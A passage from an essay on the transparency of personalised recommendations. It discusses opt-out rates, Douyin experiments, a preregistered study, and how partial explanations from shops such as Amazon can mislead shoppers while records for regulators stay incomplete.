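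Johnson, Shriver and Du (2020) found in *Consumer Privacy Choice in Online Advertising* that only 0.23% of ad views in the United States came from people who had opted out of behavioural advertising. If the same share of Alibaba's customers had turned off personalised recommendations and then behaved like those in its experiment, the company would have lost about 0.2% of its sales through homepage recommendations. Shops that fear explanations will lead customers to turn off personalisation may therefore be overestimating the risk, at least while the setting is hard to find.

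People who leave personalisation on may not know that they can turn it off, or what the service would be like without it, so a low opt-out rate doesn't mean that they have considered the choice and are happy with personalisation. *Algorithm-driven Personalization and Digital Addiction* (2022) describes an experiment in which some Douyin users received an incentive to turn personalisation off for four weeks. Afterwards they used the app less than a comparison group, felt more negative about it and said they worked or studied more efficiently. Because of the incentive, the experiment can't show how many people would turn personalisation off unprompted.

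In *How Different Information Nudges Influence Users to Disable Douyin’s Personalized Recommendation Algorithm*, Gao, Lyu and Meng (2025) later registered a plan for an experiment to measure that more directly. They would recruit 1,200 Douyin users and divide them into three equal groups. One group would first read that turning personalisation off could help prevent overuse, and another that it could broaden the information they saw. These two groups would swap messages a week later. The third would read unrelated text. Participants would upload screenshots of their settings, so the researchers wouldn't have to rely on self-reports.

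The registry entry still listed no results in April 2026. The planned sample could reliably detect a difference of about 10 percentage points if roughly half of users turned personalisation off, or about 4 points if only about 5% did. It would therefore reveal a strong response but could miss the small change that a one-line explanation in a shop might produce. The messages also give reasons for turning personalisation off, whereas a shop's explanation would probably be neutral or favour keeping it on.

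### When a vague explanation is worse than none

Hiding an explanation limits its effect on the average shopper, and a partial explanation may mislead the people who do find it. In the bookshop experiment by Kim and colleagues, people became less interested in the ad when they learned that the data came from another website, which suggests why a company might prefer partial explanations. It can avoid that reaction without lying by mentioning only a more acceptable source.

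A partial explanation can leave people knowing less than they did before. In a made-up example, 50 of 100 customers suspect that Amazon uses their conversations with Alexa to recommend products, but only 20 still suspect it after reading the US help page, with its short list of purchases, owned items and ratings. Amazon says elsewhere that it does use these conversations, so 30 people have moved from a correct guess to a wrong one. Asking people how transparent a shop seems wouldn't reveal this problem, but researchers could easily test for it by asking them what data the shop uses, both before and after they read its help page.

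People notice some kinds of vagueness. In *This is Transparency to Me*, Luria (2022) worked with 30 social media users to design reports about recommendation algorithms. The participants wanted to know what data a platform had collected or inferred, what it had obtained from others and from whom. They disliked general phrases such as "to improve user experiences" and wanted specific examples. But an explanation can be specific and still leave out data the platform used. A reader who sees "Based on your past purchases" can't tell from that phrase whether other data was involved.

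For that reason, New York's sentence about prices is less likely to mislead than many more detailed messages. It leaves out almost everything, but it states the fact that a shopper would otherwise have to guess, without appearing to list the data. A shop could similarly add "We also used other information about you" to a partial explanation, with a link to the rest.

Defenders of weak disclosure usually argue that shoppers aren't its only readers. Verbraucherzentrale Bayern could challenge Amazon's account of its ranking because Amazon had published one, and the court could compare that text with the law. An ad archive can help researchers and regulators even if no shopper opens it. Before Amazon's risk assessments became public, Bouchaud and Çetin had to examine the company's recommender from the outside.

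This is a good argument for publishing more, but it doesn't justify a misleading message beside a product. Researchers need weights, targeting criteria and records they can check, and a vague sentence gives them little of that. The documents written for regulators also have gaps. Amazon replaced some passages in the public version of its risk assessment with the word "Confidential". A platform could give shoppers a short, accurate reason and give researchers the detailed records needed to test it.
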